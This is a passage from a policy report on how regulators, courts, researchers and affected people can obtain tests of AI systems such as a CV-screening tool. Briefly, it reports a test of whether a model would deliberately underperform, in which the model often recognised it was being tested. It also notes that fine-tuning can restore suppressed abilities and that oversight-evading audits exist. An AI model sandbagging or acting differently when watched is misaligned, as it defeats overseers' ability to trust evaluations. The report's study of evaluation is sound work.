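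Drugs and AI systems also differ in how easily regulators can measure exposure, the number of people who have used or encountered the product. Drug regulators can estimate it from sales and prescriptions, which lets them turn a number of cases into a rough rate. An AI company could often measure it more accurately, because its servers can count every CV the tool scores. But the company holds those counts, and a model that runs inside hundreds of other firms' products may reach people its developer doesn't know about. The ratio avoids this problem because it needs only reports. Regulators could calculate it for AI systems if they collected complaints in one database and described the harms in standard terms, as they do for drugs.

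Drug regulators' leverage over companies would be the hardest part of this system to copy for AI. A company needs an authorization to sell a drug, and to get one it has to show that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The regulator can make a study a condition of the authorization and suspend the authorization if the results are bad. Most AI systems don't need a regulator's authorization, so there is none to attach a study to. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will check their own compliance before selling the systems. Authorities can fine a provider or remove its system from the market, but they generally have to establish a breach or a serious risk first, and they may need the test to do that.

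Requiring authorization for all AI would be a very burdensome way to get this leverage. Drug trials take years and test a product for particular conditions, while people use a general-purpose model for recipes, legal advice and thousands of other things, more than any trial could cover. The case for authorization is stronger for narrow uses with serious consequences, such as screening job applicants, where a regulator could at least state what the tool is supposed to do.

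A legislature could also adopt the compulsory study without requiring authorization before sale. The law could let a regulator with concerns about a system order a test, approve the protocol before the test starts, and suspend sales if the company misses the deadline. The CV vendor would then have a reason to cooperate even though it never needed approval to sell its tool.

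## People without a statutory right: courts, independent testing and proposals for reform

The women whom the CV-screening tool rejected cannot order a test under any of these laws, and neither can their union, a charity or a newspaper. They can complain to an authority. If it doesn't act, they can sue, or test the system themselves without the developer's permission.

### What a lawsuit can obtain

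In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other before trial, a process called discovery. It can also send subpoenas, which are binding demands for evidence, to companies outside the case. When the two sides disagree, a judge decides what a company has to hand over. A claimant usually reaches this stage only if the claim survives a motion to dismiss, meaning the judge accepts that the alleged facts, if true, would break the law. Defendants in criminal cases have separate rights to examine the evidence against them.

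Courts in most EU countries order much less disclosure, so the leading examples are American.

### The source code in a murder case

In April 2017, two gunmen fired into a group in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his path. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors used TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed sample points to a particular person. Its results linked Pickett to both items.

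New Jersey's courts had never ruled on TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted it as reliable. Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code and for records of how its developer, Cybergenetics, had designed and tested it. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, answered that the code was a trade secret and that more than 30 validation studies and publications made reviewing it unnecessary. He also estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take one person about eight and a half years.

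Cybergenetics did offer an inspection. The defence's expert could look at the code under supervision and on camera, and take notes by hand, but would automatically owe $1 million for any breach of the terms. The expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that he would not be able to run the code or email specialists in other fields about it. The trial judge sided with the prosecution.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a state appeals court reversed that decision. It held that a defendant facing evidence from new DNA software of this kind can get the source code and development records if he shows a specific need for them. Judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how they can protect the company's secrets, and any other circumstances particular to the case. The defence would work under a protective order, which limits who can see the material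 and what they can do with it. The court wanted this order to have "teeth", according to Criminal Legal News, and listed possible penalties including criminal contempt and suspension of a lawyer's licence.

The court had good reasons to doubt that validation studies were enough. Adams examined a similar program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions and found that the code did not carry out the method described in its validation studies. Upturn, a technology and justice nonprofit, pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. The court also relied on errors in a rival program, STRmix. Its developer, STRmix (2021), replied that some briefs in the case had described its software incorrectly.

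The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether TrueAllele was reliable. Its ruling is binding precedent in New Jersey, but it helps fairly few people. A rejected job applicant, for example, could not make Pickett's arguments that his liberty was at stake and that the prosecution had chosen to rely on the software.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles without permission. They asked for records of ChatGPT's conversations, partly to find out how often it reproduces their work. OpenAI offered to search a sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those involving the publishers. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this proposal and in November 2025 ordered the company to produce the whole sample.

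OpenAI (2025) objected that 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did. The people who wrote the rest had not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read them. According to the National Law Review, Wang considered three safeguards sufficient: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would restrict how the lawyers used the data. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

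The second safeguard, anonymization, is the weakest. A column titled *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argued that people with a little skill can re-identify many of the people in almost any "anonymized" dataset. Chats are especially risky because someone might mention her illness, her job and her small town in a single message. The protective order would still make it unlawful for the lawyers to misuse what they learned.

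In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million records (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). ChatGPT generated them before OpenAI added a filter that stops it from repeating protected books and articles, so they could show how it behaved without the filter. That July the publishers asked for penalties against OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search conversations for their work (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

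OpenAI also cites the conversations to argue that verbatim copying is rare. Its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, about one in every 830,000, and the company says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)). But most ChatGPT users are not asking for a news article, so a rate across all conversations is weak evidence of what happens when someone does. ChatGPT could also replace an article by summarizing it without copying a sentence. In internal records unsealed in September 2026, the head of ChatGPT described AI products as "largely substitutive" for publishers (Abu-Fadel's *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (2026)).

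Outsiders cannot properly check either side's analysis because OpenAI's full brief and the publishers' brief of the same day are both under seal. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the judge had not ruled on the main legal questions by early November.

### Mobley v. Workday

A third case closely resembles the example of the invented CV tool. Workday sells recruitment software that more than 11,500 organizations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its AI tools and never got one. Some rejections allegedly came within hours. He sued in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the judge let the case continue on the theory that the tools disproportionately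 harm certain groups, but rejected the claim that Workday intended this harm. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim.

The plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias-testing data, its customers' data about applicants, and reports on its own workforce that it had prepared for the US government. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ordered Workday to hand over only the workforce reports, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The reports were relevant because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff.

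Attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the bias tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were done to obtain legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests did not oblige it to reveal them.

She denied the request for the customers' data because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. Some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

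Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm advises employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. If vendors follow this advice, some of the best evidence of discrimination will become much harder to get. The EU's AI Act may limit the problem, because a vendor that has to describe its bias tests in documents for regulators could not easily claim that the tests were only for its lawyers.

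The plaintiffs' lawyers have also struggled. In her *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote that, two days before a major deadline, they seemed to have done little to gather evidence. They had received Workday's customer list three months earlier but had not sent any subpoenas. Workday's evidence suggested that they had left whole volumes of documents unread for months.

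The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent all affected applicants as a class. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked the judge to break up the group suing over age. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

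Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for Workday, because people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit. A useful comparison would also need the records of successful applicants, which are in the data that the plaintiffs could not get from Workday.

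The hearing on both requests is on March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. None of the orders in these three cases made a company run a new test. A lawsuit also requires a legal claim, and a journalist who only wants to know whether a tool is fair does not have one.

### Testing without permission

Anyone with an ordinary account can test ChatGPT today. AlgorithmWatch had no special access when it found Google's summaries naming the wrong German chancellor. But terms of service often forbid what testers need to do, such as sending automated questions, opening accounts under false names or trying to get around safeguards. The company can close the tester's account or sue for breach of contract. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed its image generator producing near-copies of scenes from films.

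Testers in the US have also worried about prosecution under the federal anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to check for discrimination. A federal court in Washington concluded that breaking a public website's terms of service would not in itself be a crime under that law. The sites could still close any fake accounts.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor to remove the remaining risks. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where many companies already promised not to sue people who reported flaws in good faith. AI companies' versions of that promise tended to cover security flaws but not research into bias or harmful answers. They also suggested that universities or other independent bodies could decide which researchers' accounts to protect, so that a company could not reserve protection for researchers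 friendly to it.

In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a larger group led by Longpre proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, programs at each developer to receive the reports, and a shared center to pass them on. The center matters because a technique that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its competitors' models, which remain exposed if the tester tells only the first company.

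Developers have adopted parts of this. Those that signed the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, but only for the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders for finding ways around their safeguards against biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 program accepted only selected applicants, who had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A program like that would not help a tester who finds that a chatbot suggests lower salaries to women.

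Testers cannot get an ordinary account for the CV tool, but they could apply for real jobs with pairs of invented CVs, as economists have done for decades to study discrimination. They would see only invitations and rejections, not scores, and could not tell whether the tool or a recruiter had made the decision. The applications would also waste recruiters' time.

### Plans for a British scheme

The EU's Digital Services Act does not apply in the UK, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created powers to set up a similar scheme for researchers who study online safety. On September 9, 2026, a taskforce of academics, regulators and charities published recommendations on what to do next. It found that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

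Access had been getting worse. X withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking posts, a year later. The taskforce recommended three ways to get data, because no single one would suit every study. Boutopoulou (2026), the report's lead author, describes them in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*.

Scraping public posts is the quickest route to improve. Regulators could soon publish clearer guidance on what the law allows, and Parliament could later pass a safe harbor. These steps would give British researchers some of the certainty that the European Commission's decision against X offers in the EU, although they would still see only what is public.

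The second method is data donation, in which people give researchers their own data from a platform. The taskforce wants to standardize the process and eventually let people share data continuously. Of the three methods, only this one begins with the people affected. A trade union could try something similar with a hiring tool by asking members to request their records under data protection law and pool them. The union would have the same problem as the plaintiffs against Workday, though, because members who got the job might not request their records.

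The most ambitious recommendation is an independent intermediary, set up by law, to accredit researchers and manage secure access to data that platforms do not publish. Its funding and governance are still undecided, and Boutopoulou expects the intermediary to take time. If it works, it might spare a small charity the need for its own security specialists, which was one of the heavier burdens in the EU's vetting of researchers.

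The British plans would not help with the CV tool because they cover social media and online safety, and they concern access to data rather than tests. American researchers are also waiting for legislation. According to Boutopoulou, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but it is still a bill.

### Who should be able to ask

A broader reform would let anyone affected by an AI system, or a group acting for them, ask a gatekeeper for a test. The gatekeeper could grant or refuse the request but would have to give reasons.

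The best argument for letting affected people request tests is that they often notice problems first. Mobley knew about the fast rejections because he received them. A union that hears the same story from 200 members may have better evidence than any regulator. But affected people can be wrong, and they miss some harms altogether, so their requests are more useful as leads than as proof. Drug regulators treat patients' reports the same way.

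Companies worry first about trade secrets. A gatekeeper can largely address this by separating the right to request a test from the right to see the code. The union could request a test of the CV tool without seeing its code, while an expert works under a protective order like the one in *Pickett*. That order relied on penalties that lawyers fear, such as losing their licence, which a charity volunteer doesn't have. This is a good reason to restrict who handles the code, but not who can request a test.

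The same separation makes it harder for rivals to misuse the system. In *Pickett*, both sides' proposed terms barred experts who were developing competing software. A rival vendor could still get around a ban on its own requests by funding a charity to make them, so the gatekeeper should ask who is paying, as regulators do with researchers under the Digital Services Act. This check may miss some rivals, but if the tool scores women lower, the finding matters even if a competitor prompted the test.

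Security is a more serious concern for the most advanced models. A successful test of a chatbot's safeguards might produce instructions for defeating them, and a copy of a model's weights could be stolen from a tester's computer. Because checking the requester's background would not remove either risk, the gatekeeper would have to control the test itself, for example by keeping the weights on the developer's computers and delaying publication until the developer has fixed the flaw.

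The ChatGPT order shows that a gatekeeper cannot fully solve the privacy problem. Two judges examined the issue carefully, and the lawyers still received millions of conversations unrelated to the case. A gatekeeper can demand a smaller sample or a secure environment, but some risk remains whenever outsiders read real people's records. Tests with invented inputs avoid that risk. A right to request a test could therefore be safer for the public than a right to request data, though it requires more work from the developer.

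The hardest objection is that requests could overload the gatekeeper, because screening moves the work there from the company. The plaintiffs say employers received more than 356 million job applications through Workday's software in 2024. If one application in 100,000 led to a request for a test, a regulator would receive over 3,500 requests about one company in a year. European regulators have been slow to deal with a few dozen applications for platform data.

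A regulator could pool requests, as drug regulators do with side-effect reports, and order one test when enough people describe the same problem. It would then not have to assess thousands of requests one at a time, which no regulator could do. Requests from unions and equality bodies, which have already gathered many cases, could be considered first. The law would also need to set a deadline for answering and provide a way to appeal, both of which Americans already have when they petition the FDA about a drug.

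## How much access different questions need

How much access a gatekeeper should order for a test of the CV-screening tool depends on the question the test is meant to answer. Ordering as much as possible would be expensive and put secrets at risk, and it might not help.

Much of the recent debate goes back to Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that black-box access, which only lets testers query a model, is not enough for a rigorous audit. At the time, outside testers of the leading proprietary models rarely got anything more. The paper sets out which testing techniques need only queries, which need a model's internals, and which need documents or training data. Its case for deeper access is strongest when the aim is to find hidden flaws, while other questions need less access or a different kind.

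### Matched applicants

Black-box access is enough to compare matched CVs from women and men, but the number of pairs testers need depends on what the tool returns. Suppose it gives scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and takes two points off every woman's score. Testers who see the scores will notice this within a few pairs. Those who see just "pass" or "reject" will notice it only when the two points push a woman below the cut-off, which happens in about 2% of pairs. With 100 pairs, there is a 13% chance (0.98^100) that they see no difference and wrongly conclude that the tool is fair.

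The chatbot that suggests lower salaries to women poses a similar problem, because its answers vary. Testers could ask the same question hundreds of times and average the answers. They would need fewer attempts if they could see the model's log-probabilities, which show how likely it was to choose each possible next piece of text (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026).

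Matched pairs can also miss discrimination. If the vendor removes names before scoring, changing the first name will have no effect, even if the tool marks down graduates of women's colleges. Casper and colleagues warn that black-box results depend on which inputs the testers think to try. A list of what the tool reads from each CV would help testers choose better pairs, and the vendor could supply it without revealing its code.

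### What happened to women last year

Testers need operating data, including each applicant's sex and outcome, to find out whether the tool disadvantaged women last year. Testing it with invented CVs cannot show this.

Suppose the tool takes ten points off for any career break longer than six months. If more women than men had taken long breaks, the tool would reject more women. But testers with only black-box access might conclude that it doesn't disadvantage women, because a woman and a man with identical CVs would get identical scores.

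In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights relied on operating data to investigate an algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to detect fraud in childcare allowances. The institute had only tables comparing past decisions for women and men, and could not query the algorithm. Its analysis still served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) discusses the case and also measures how poor data can mislead auditors.

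The researchers trained models on two public datasets, one of about 26,000 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia and one of about 222,000 people in New York. They then audited the models repeatedly while making the data worse. Samples of fewer than 1,000 people were unreliable. In one case, the true gap between Black and white people was seven percentage points, but more than one in ten samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong group as disadvantaged. If auditors ran incomplete records through the model again, a single important missing field could make a large gap look smaller.

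Zaccour and colleagues also cite research showing that guessing which group someone belongs to from other information is unreliable. An equality body that had to infer sex from first names would therefore have much weaker evidence.

The Dutch case supports an argument against overemphasizing a model's internals. Discrimination law is mostly about how people are treated and what happens to them, so operating data may be worth more to an equality body than the tool's weights. This is largely compatible with Casper and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with flaws that ordinary use might not reveal. But operating data is available only after a tool has been used. With black-box access, auditors can inspect a system prospectively, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists as an advantage.

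### Why the scores differ

Suppose that adding a year of parental leave to a CV lowers its score by ten points. Testers with black-box access might not know whether the tool penalizes parents, penalizes any gap, or just counts months of experience. They could try a year of illness, then a year of travel, and so on, without ever being sure that they had thought of the right explanation. The vendor's list of features, with the importance of each, could answer the question much faster. To find out where the tool learned the pattern, they would need the training data or records of how the vendor built the tool.

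Asking the system for its reasons is not a good substitute. According to Casper and colleagues, language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached those decisions. For example, the salary chatbot might say that it considered only experience when other factors affected its answer.

With internal access, testers could train a small program to guess an applicant's sex from the tool's internal computations. If the program did no better than chance, the tool would probably not be using sex, even indirectly. If the program did better than chance, that would prove less, since the tool might contain information about sex without using it. Casper and colleagues describe a similar check for whether a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics. These methods are still developing, and a tester could fail to find information that is there.

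Outsiders who cannot get access sometimes build a copy of the system. The French nonprofit La Quadrature du Net did this in 2023 with an algorithm that France's family allowance fund used to detect fraud, and tested its copy on invented people. In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, copies gave reliable results if the auditors knew the model's type and settings and had enough data. For the parole model, they needed about 2.6 times as much data as for an audit of the original. With worse information about the model, an auditor could easily end up explaining the copy's behavior rather than the original's.

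### Rare and severe failures

Suppose the salary chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every 100,000 conversations. A tester who tried 10,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it do so. But if people had ten million conversations with it each day, it would give such advice about 100 times.

As a rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in N conversations, a tester needs about 3 × N conversations without a failure, or 300,000 in this case. The test conversations also have to resemble real ones.

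Internal access can make the search for failures more efficient. Gradients show how small changes to an input would affect the output, so a tester can use them to work toward a failure instead of waiting for one. Some of the inputs found this way look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of. Testers can also fine-tune a model, meaning train it further. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can bring back abilities that the developer had trained the model not to show.

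Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights are public. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried full internal access on closed models.

More resources can matter as much as deeper access. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what the model could do, so OpenAI recommends describing such results as a lower bound.

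The same document shows why a model's written reasoning can be valuable. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it had identified the task as an alignment test. Testers who saw only the answers could have been too confident that the model would behave the same way in real use.

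### Graded levels of access

Several groups have since tried to define standard levels of access. The most detailed proposal, in *Frontier AI Auditing* by Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading AI companies.

| Level | Typical access and length | What an audit could conclude | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents; weeks to a few months | Testers found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Deliberate concealment; practices that differ from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
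| AAL-2 | Some internal access, logs, records of decisions and staff interviews; months | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Full access to all models and training data, and a right to examine anything; several years | The company has trained no undisclosed models above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
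| AAL-4 | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections; continuous | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors must take on trust. A requester who suspects a company is lying would get little from AAL-1, in which auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic later that year resembled AAL-2 in length and use of interviews, although METR studied one question rather than the whole company.

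Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities. They consider model access, information and time separately, because more of one often cannot make up for a lack of another. For example, extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read it.

- AL1 combines black-box access with basic information. It supports basic assurance, and evaluators will probably find only obvious weaknesses. It might suit a minor update.
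- AL2 adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning and details of the company's own tests. It supports more targeted and reliable results, and might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- AL3 adds full internal access and complete internal reports. It probably supports the most accurate assessment, and might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

AL1 and AL2 include at least 20 working days of testing, and AL3 includes more. In 2025, evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, but this is their interpretation, because the code does not define the term.

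In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the same three levels but divide access into more kinds. For example, they separate permission to read a model's internals from permission to change them. They found no widely accepted framework that matches types of evaluation to types of access. Their work does not cover tests by government regulators. Google supported it.

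AEF-1, a published standard from a group of evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum, is simpler because it has no access levels. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, applies the standard by asking for versions with and without safeguards. It discloses in its reports which versions it tested and whether it had too little access to assess something properly, so readers can judge the results without knowing about access levels.

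None of these proposals was written for hiring tools, and a gatekeeper could wrongly assume that a higher level of access is always better. An equality body should not need $300,000 to test a hiring tool by submitting pairs of CVs.

### Keeping secrets during a test

Developers can give deep access without handing over a copy of the system, but the safeguards usually make it harder for others to repeat the test and check the result.

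Tests that use remote queries are the easiest to repeat. The model stays on the developer's computers while testers send instructions and receive results. Testers might first practice on a mock version, then submit their finished test for the developer to run on the real one. Log-probabilities can still reveal details of the model's design, so some risk remains. A second team could repeat the test if the developer gave it the same access and kept the version that was tested available.

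Testers using a secure room work at the developer's offices, on the developer's equipment. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Testers can examine a system more freely than through a remote connection, with less risk of a leak. But anyone who wants to check their work needs access to the same room, and the room's rules can prevent a proper test. Under the inspection terms offered in *Pickett*, for example, the expert could not have run the code.

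Staged disclosure means releasing the least sensitive material first and more only if the testers still need it. Testers might stop too early, though, because the first documents look fine. A company can also limit the most sensitive material to a few members of the testing team, but their colleagues may then be unable to check the most important evidence. Companies planning a merger already use similar "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. If a company refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors count the refusal against it.

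Non-disclosure agreements let testers see almost anything but limit what they can disclose. If an agreement covers the test method, other researchers cannot copy the method. Narrower terms do less damage. For example, SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for removal from its public reports, but does not let them hide bad results. It also states whether any removal affected its conclusions.

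Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that it is difficult to fully trust an evaluation without this protection. SecureBio keeps some of its questions entirely private and gives developers only overall scores. A test can also be run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that hides the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in public use. However, keeping the questions secret prevents outsiders from rerunning the test.

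Personal data needs different protection. The vendor could give the equality body only totals, such as how many women and men the tool passed, after adding a little random noise to hide whether any one person is in the data. If the tool passed 2,700 of 10,000 women and 3,000 of 10,000 men, changing each total by a few people would hardly affect the gap. In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, noisy totals usually gave accurate results, except with small samples or very heavy noise. The vendor could publish the noisy totals so that anyone could repeat the calculation, but they couldn't check the records behind it.

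Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, worked much worse. One method always made the models look fair, however large the real gap was, so anyone could repeat an analysis of that data and get the same wrong answer.

### The routes side by side

This table compares the ways of getting a test or data, including those that depend on the developer's consent or need no permission.

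| Route | Who may ask | Who decides | Ground | Access | Who runs the test | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's consent | Anyone | The developer | Whatever the developer accepts | Whatever the two sides agree | Usually the outside evaluator | The evaluator, and often the public after redactions |
| Digital Services Act, unpublished data | Researchers at research organizations | The regulator in the platform's country | Research on systemic risks in the EU or measures against them | Data and some documents | No new test; researchers analyze the data | The public sees the findings but not the data |
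| Digital Services Act, public data | Researchers, with or without an affiliation | The platform at first, under the Commission's supervision | Research on systemic risks in the EU | Public data, including by scraping | No new test; researchers analyze the data | The researchers, who can publish findings |
| AI Act, Article 77 | Listed fundamental-rights authorities | The market surveillance authority | Need for the documents; for a test, documents that do not settle whether there was a breach | Documents, then a test if the system is high-risk | The market surveillance authority, with the rights body closely involved | Both authorities, under confidentiality rules |
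| AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that build on a model can complain; the scientific panel can send an alert | The AI Office | Insufficient information about compliance, or a systemic risk | Up to the access of the developer's own employees | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission; complainants have no stated right to see it |
| Drug safety | Patients and doctors can report harm; in the US, anyone can petition | The drug regulator | Concerns about a risk; in the US, also a lack of other sufficient evidence | A compulsory study | Usually the company; in the EU, often under a protocol that the regulator approves | The regulator, and the public if the results go on a register |
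| US civil lawsuit | The parties | A judge | Relevance to a legal claim | Existing documents and data | No new test in the cases above; each side's experts analyze the evidence | The parties, often under a protective order |
| Criminal case in New Jersey | A defendant facing evidence from new DNA software | A judge | A specific need | Source code and development records | The defence's expert | The defence, under a protective order |
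| Testing without permission | Anyone with an account | Nobody, though the company can close the account | None needed | Black-box access | The tester | Anyone the tester tells |

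## What a requester without technical training can ask for

A requester who can get a test still has to specify it. At the equality body, this job will probably go to a discrimination lawyer who has never trained a model. She knows what the rejected women complained about, but the vendor's engineers know far more about testing than she does.

### Requests that any result can satisfy

Her first draft might ask the vendor to "test it for bias", but several different tests would satisfy that request. Suppose the CV-screening tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, and agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of the applicants of each sex. The vendor could truthfully reply that the tool is equally accurate for women and men. It could also compare average scores, or compare older and younger applicants and leave out sex.

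A tester who wanted to embarrass the vendor could satisfy the request just as easily. If the tester made 20 independent comparisons between groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a fair tool would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of appearing biased in at least one.

Official bodies make vague requests too. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) reports that policymakers are broadly enthusiastic about algorithm audits but often give little detail about what an audit would involve.

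Asking the vendor to "prove it is safe" is no better. No number of tests can rule out every harm, so the vendor cannot do what the lawyer asks. It will send something else, such as a certificate or a list of safeguards, and she will have no basis for calling that inadequate because her request didn't say what an adequate answer would include.

### What to decide and what to leave to experts

The lawyer can decide five things without technical training: the question, the people affected, the comparison, the harm that counts and the error she can tolerate. These depend on the law and on what happened to the women, and a statistician has no special knowledge of either.

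The comparison is the easiest part of the request to get wrong. Matched CVs that differ only in the applicant's name would show whether the tool reacts to a woman's name, but they would miss a penalty for career breaks. Comparing the results of real male and female applicants would detect that penalty. EU law treats the first problem as direct discrimination and the second as indirect discrimination. The women complained that the tool rejects them more often than men, so the lawyer should ask for the comparison of real applicants.

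She also has to say whether to measure the harm as a lower chance of passing or a higher chance of being rejected. At the pass rates above, a woman's chance of passing is 20% lower than a man's. But the tool rejects 76% of women and 70% of men, so a woman's chance of being rejected is only about 9% higher. Both figures are correct, and a vendor would probably prefer to publish the smaller one.

To define tolerable error, the requester decides how large a gap would worry her and how often she can accept a wrong answer from the test. A test can raise a false alarm about a fair tool or miss a real problem in an unfair one. A missed problem would leave women at a disadvantage for years, while a false alarm would cost the vendor money and damage its reputation. She doesn't need technical training to weigh these harms against each other.

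Experts can then work out how to choose the applicants, how many they need and how to analyze the results. In practice, the two kinds of work overlap. In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues separate an assessment of ethical risk from a narrower technical assessment of bias, and explain how each depends on the other. The City of Amsterdam writes in its *Fairness Handbook* that the definition of a fair model always depends on where people develop and use it. A lawyer who has spoken to 50 rejected applicants may understand that setting better than the engineers do.

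### A one-page specification

A test specification sets out in writing what the testers will test, the version, the inputs, the measure, the pass mark, and who will run the test. The one below is for the CV tool. The lawyer fills in the first five rows, and an expert drafts the others for her to approve.

| Field | What to write | Entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Question | One sentence that the result can answer | Does the tool reject qualified women more often than qualified men? |
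| People affected | Whose treatment matters | People who applied for sales jobs through the tool in the past year and met the advertised requirements |
| Comparison | Which groups to compare | Women and men who applied for the same jobs, with sex as the applicants stated it |
| Harm that counts | The outcome to record | The tool does not pass the CV on to the employer |
| Tolerable error | The gap that matters and the acceptable risk of a wrong answer | A gap of six percentage points matters; 5% risk of a false alarm, 20% risk of missing a gap that large |
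| Version | Exactly what to test | The version that employers are using on the day of the test, with its number and date |
| Settings | Filters, thresholds and instructions | Each employer's usual filters and cut-off score |
| Number of trials | How many people or conversations | 856 women and 856 men, each scored once |
| Who runs it | A named body | The market surveillance authority or a laboratory it appoints |
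| Raw outputs | What to keep, where and for how long | Every score and decision, with its time and version; the authority keeps them for three years |
| Reading the result | A rule that everyone accepts before the test | Calculate the 95% confidence interval for the gap. All above zero: the tool passes fewer women. All below six points: no gap that large. Otherwise: unsettled, so run a larger test on new applicants |

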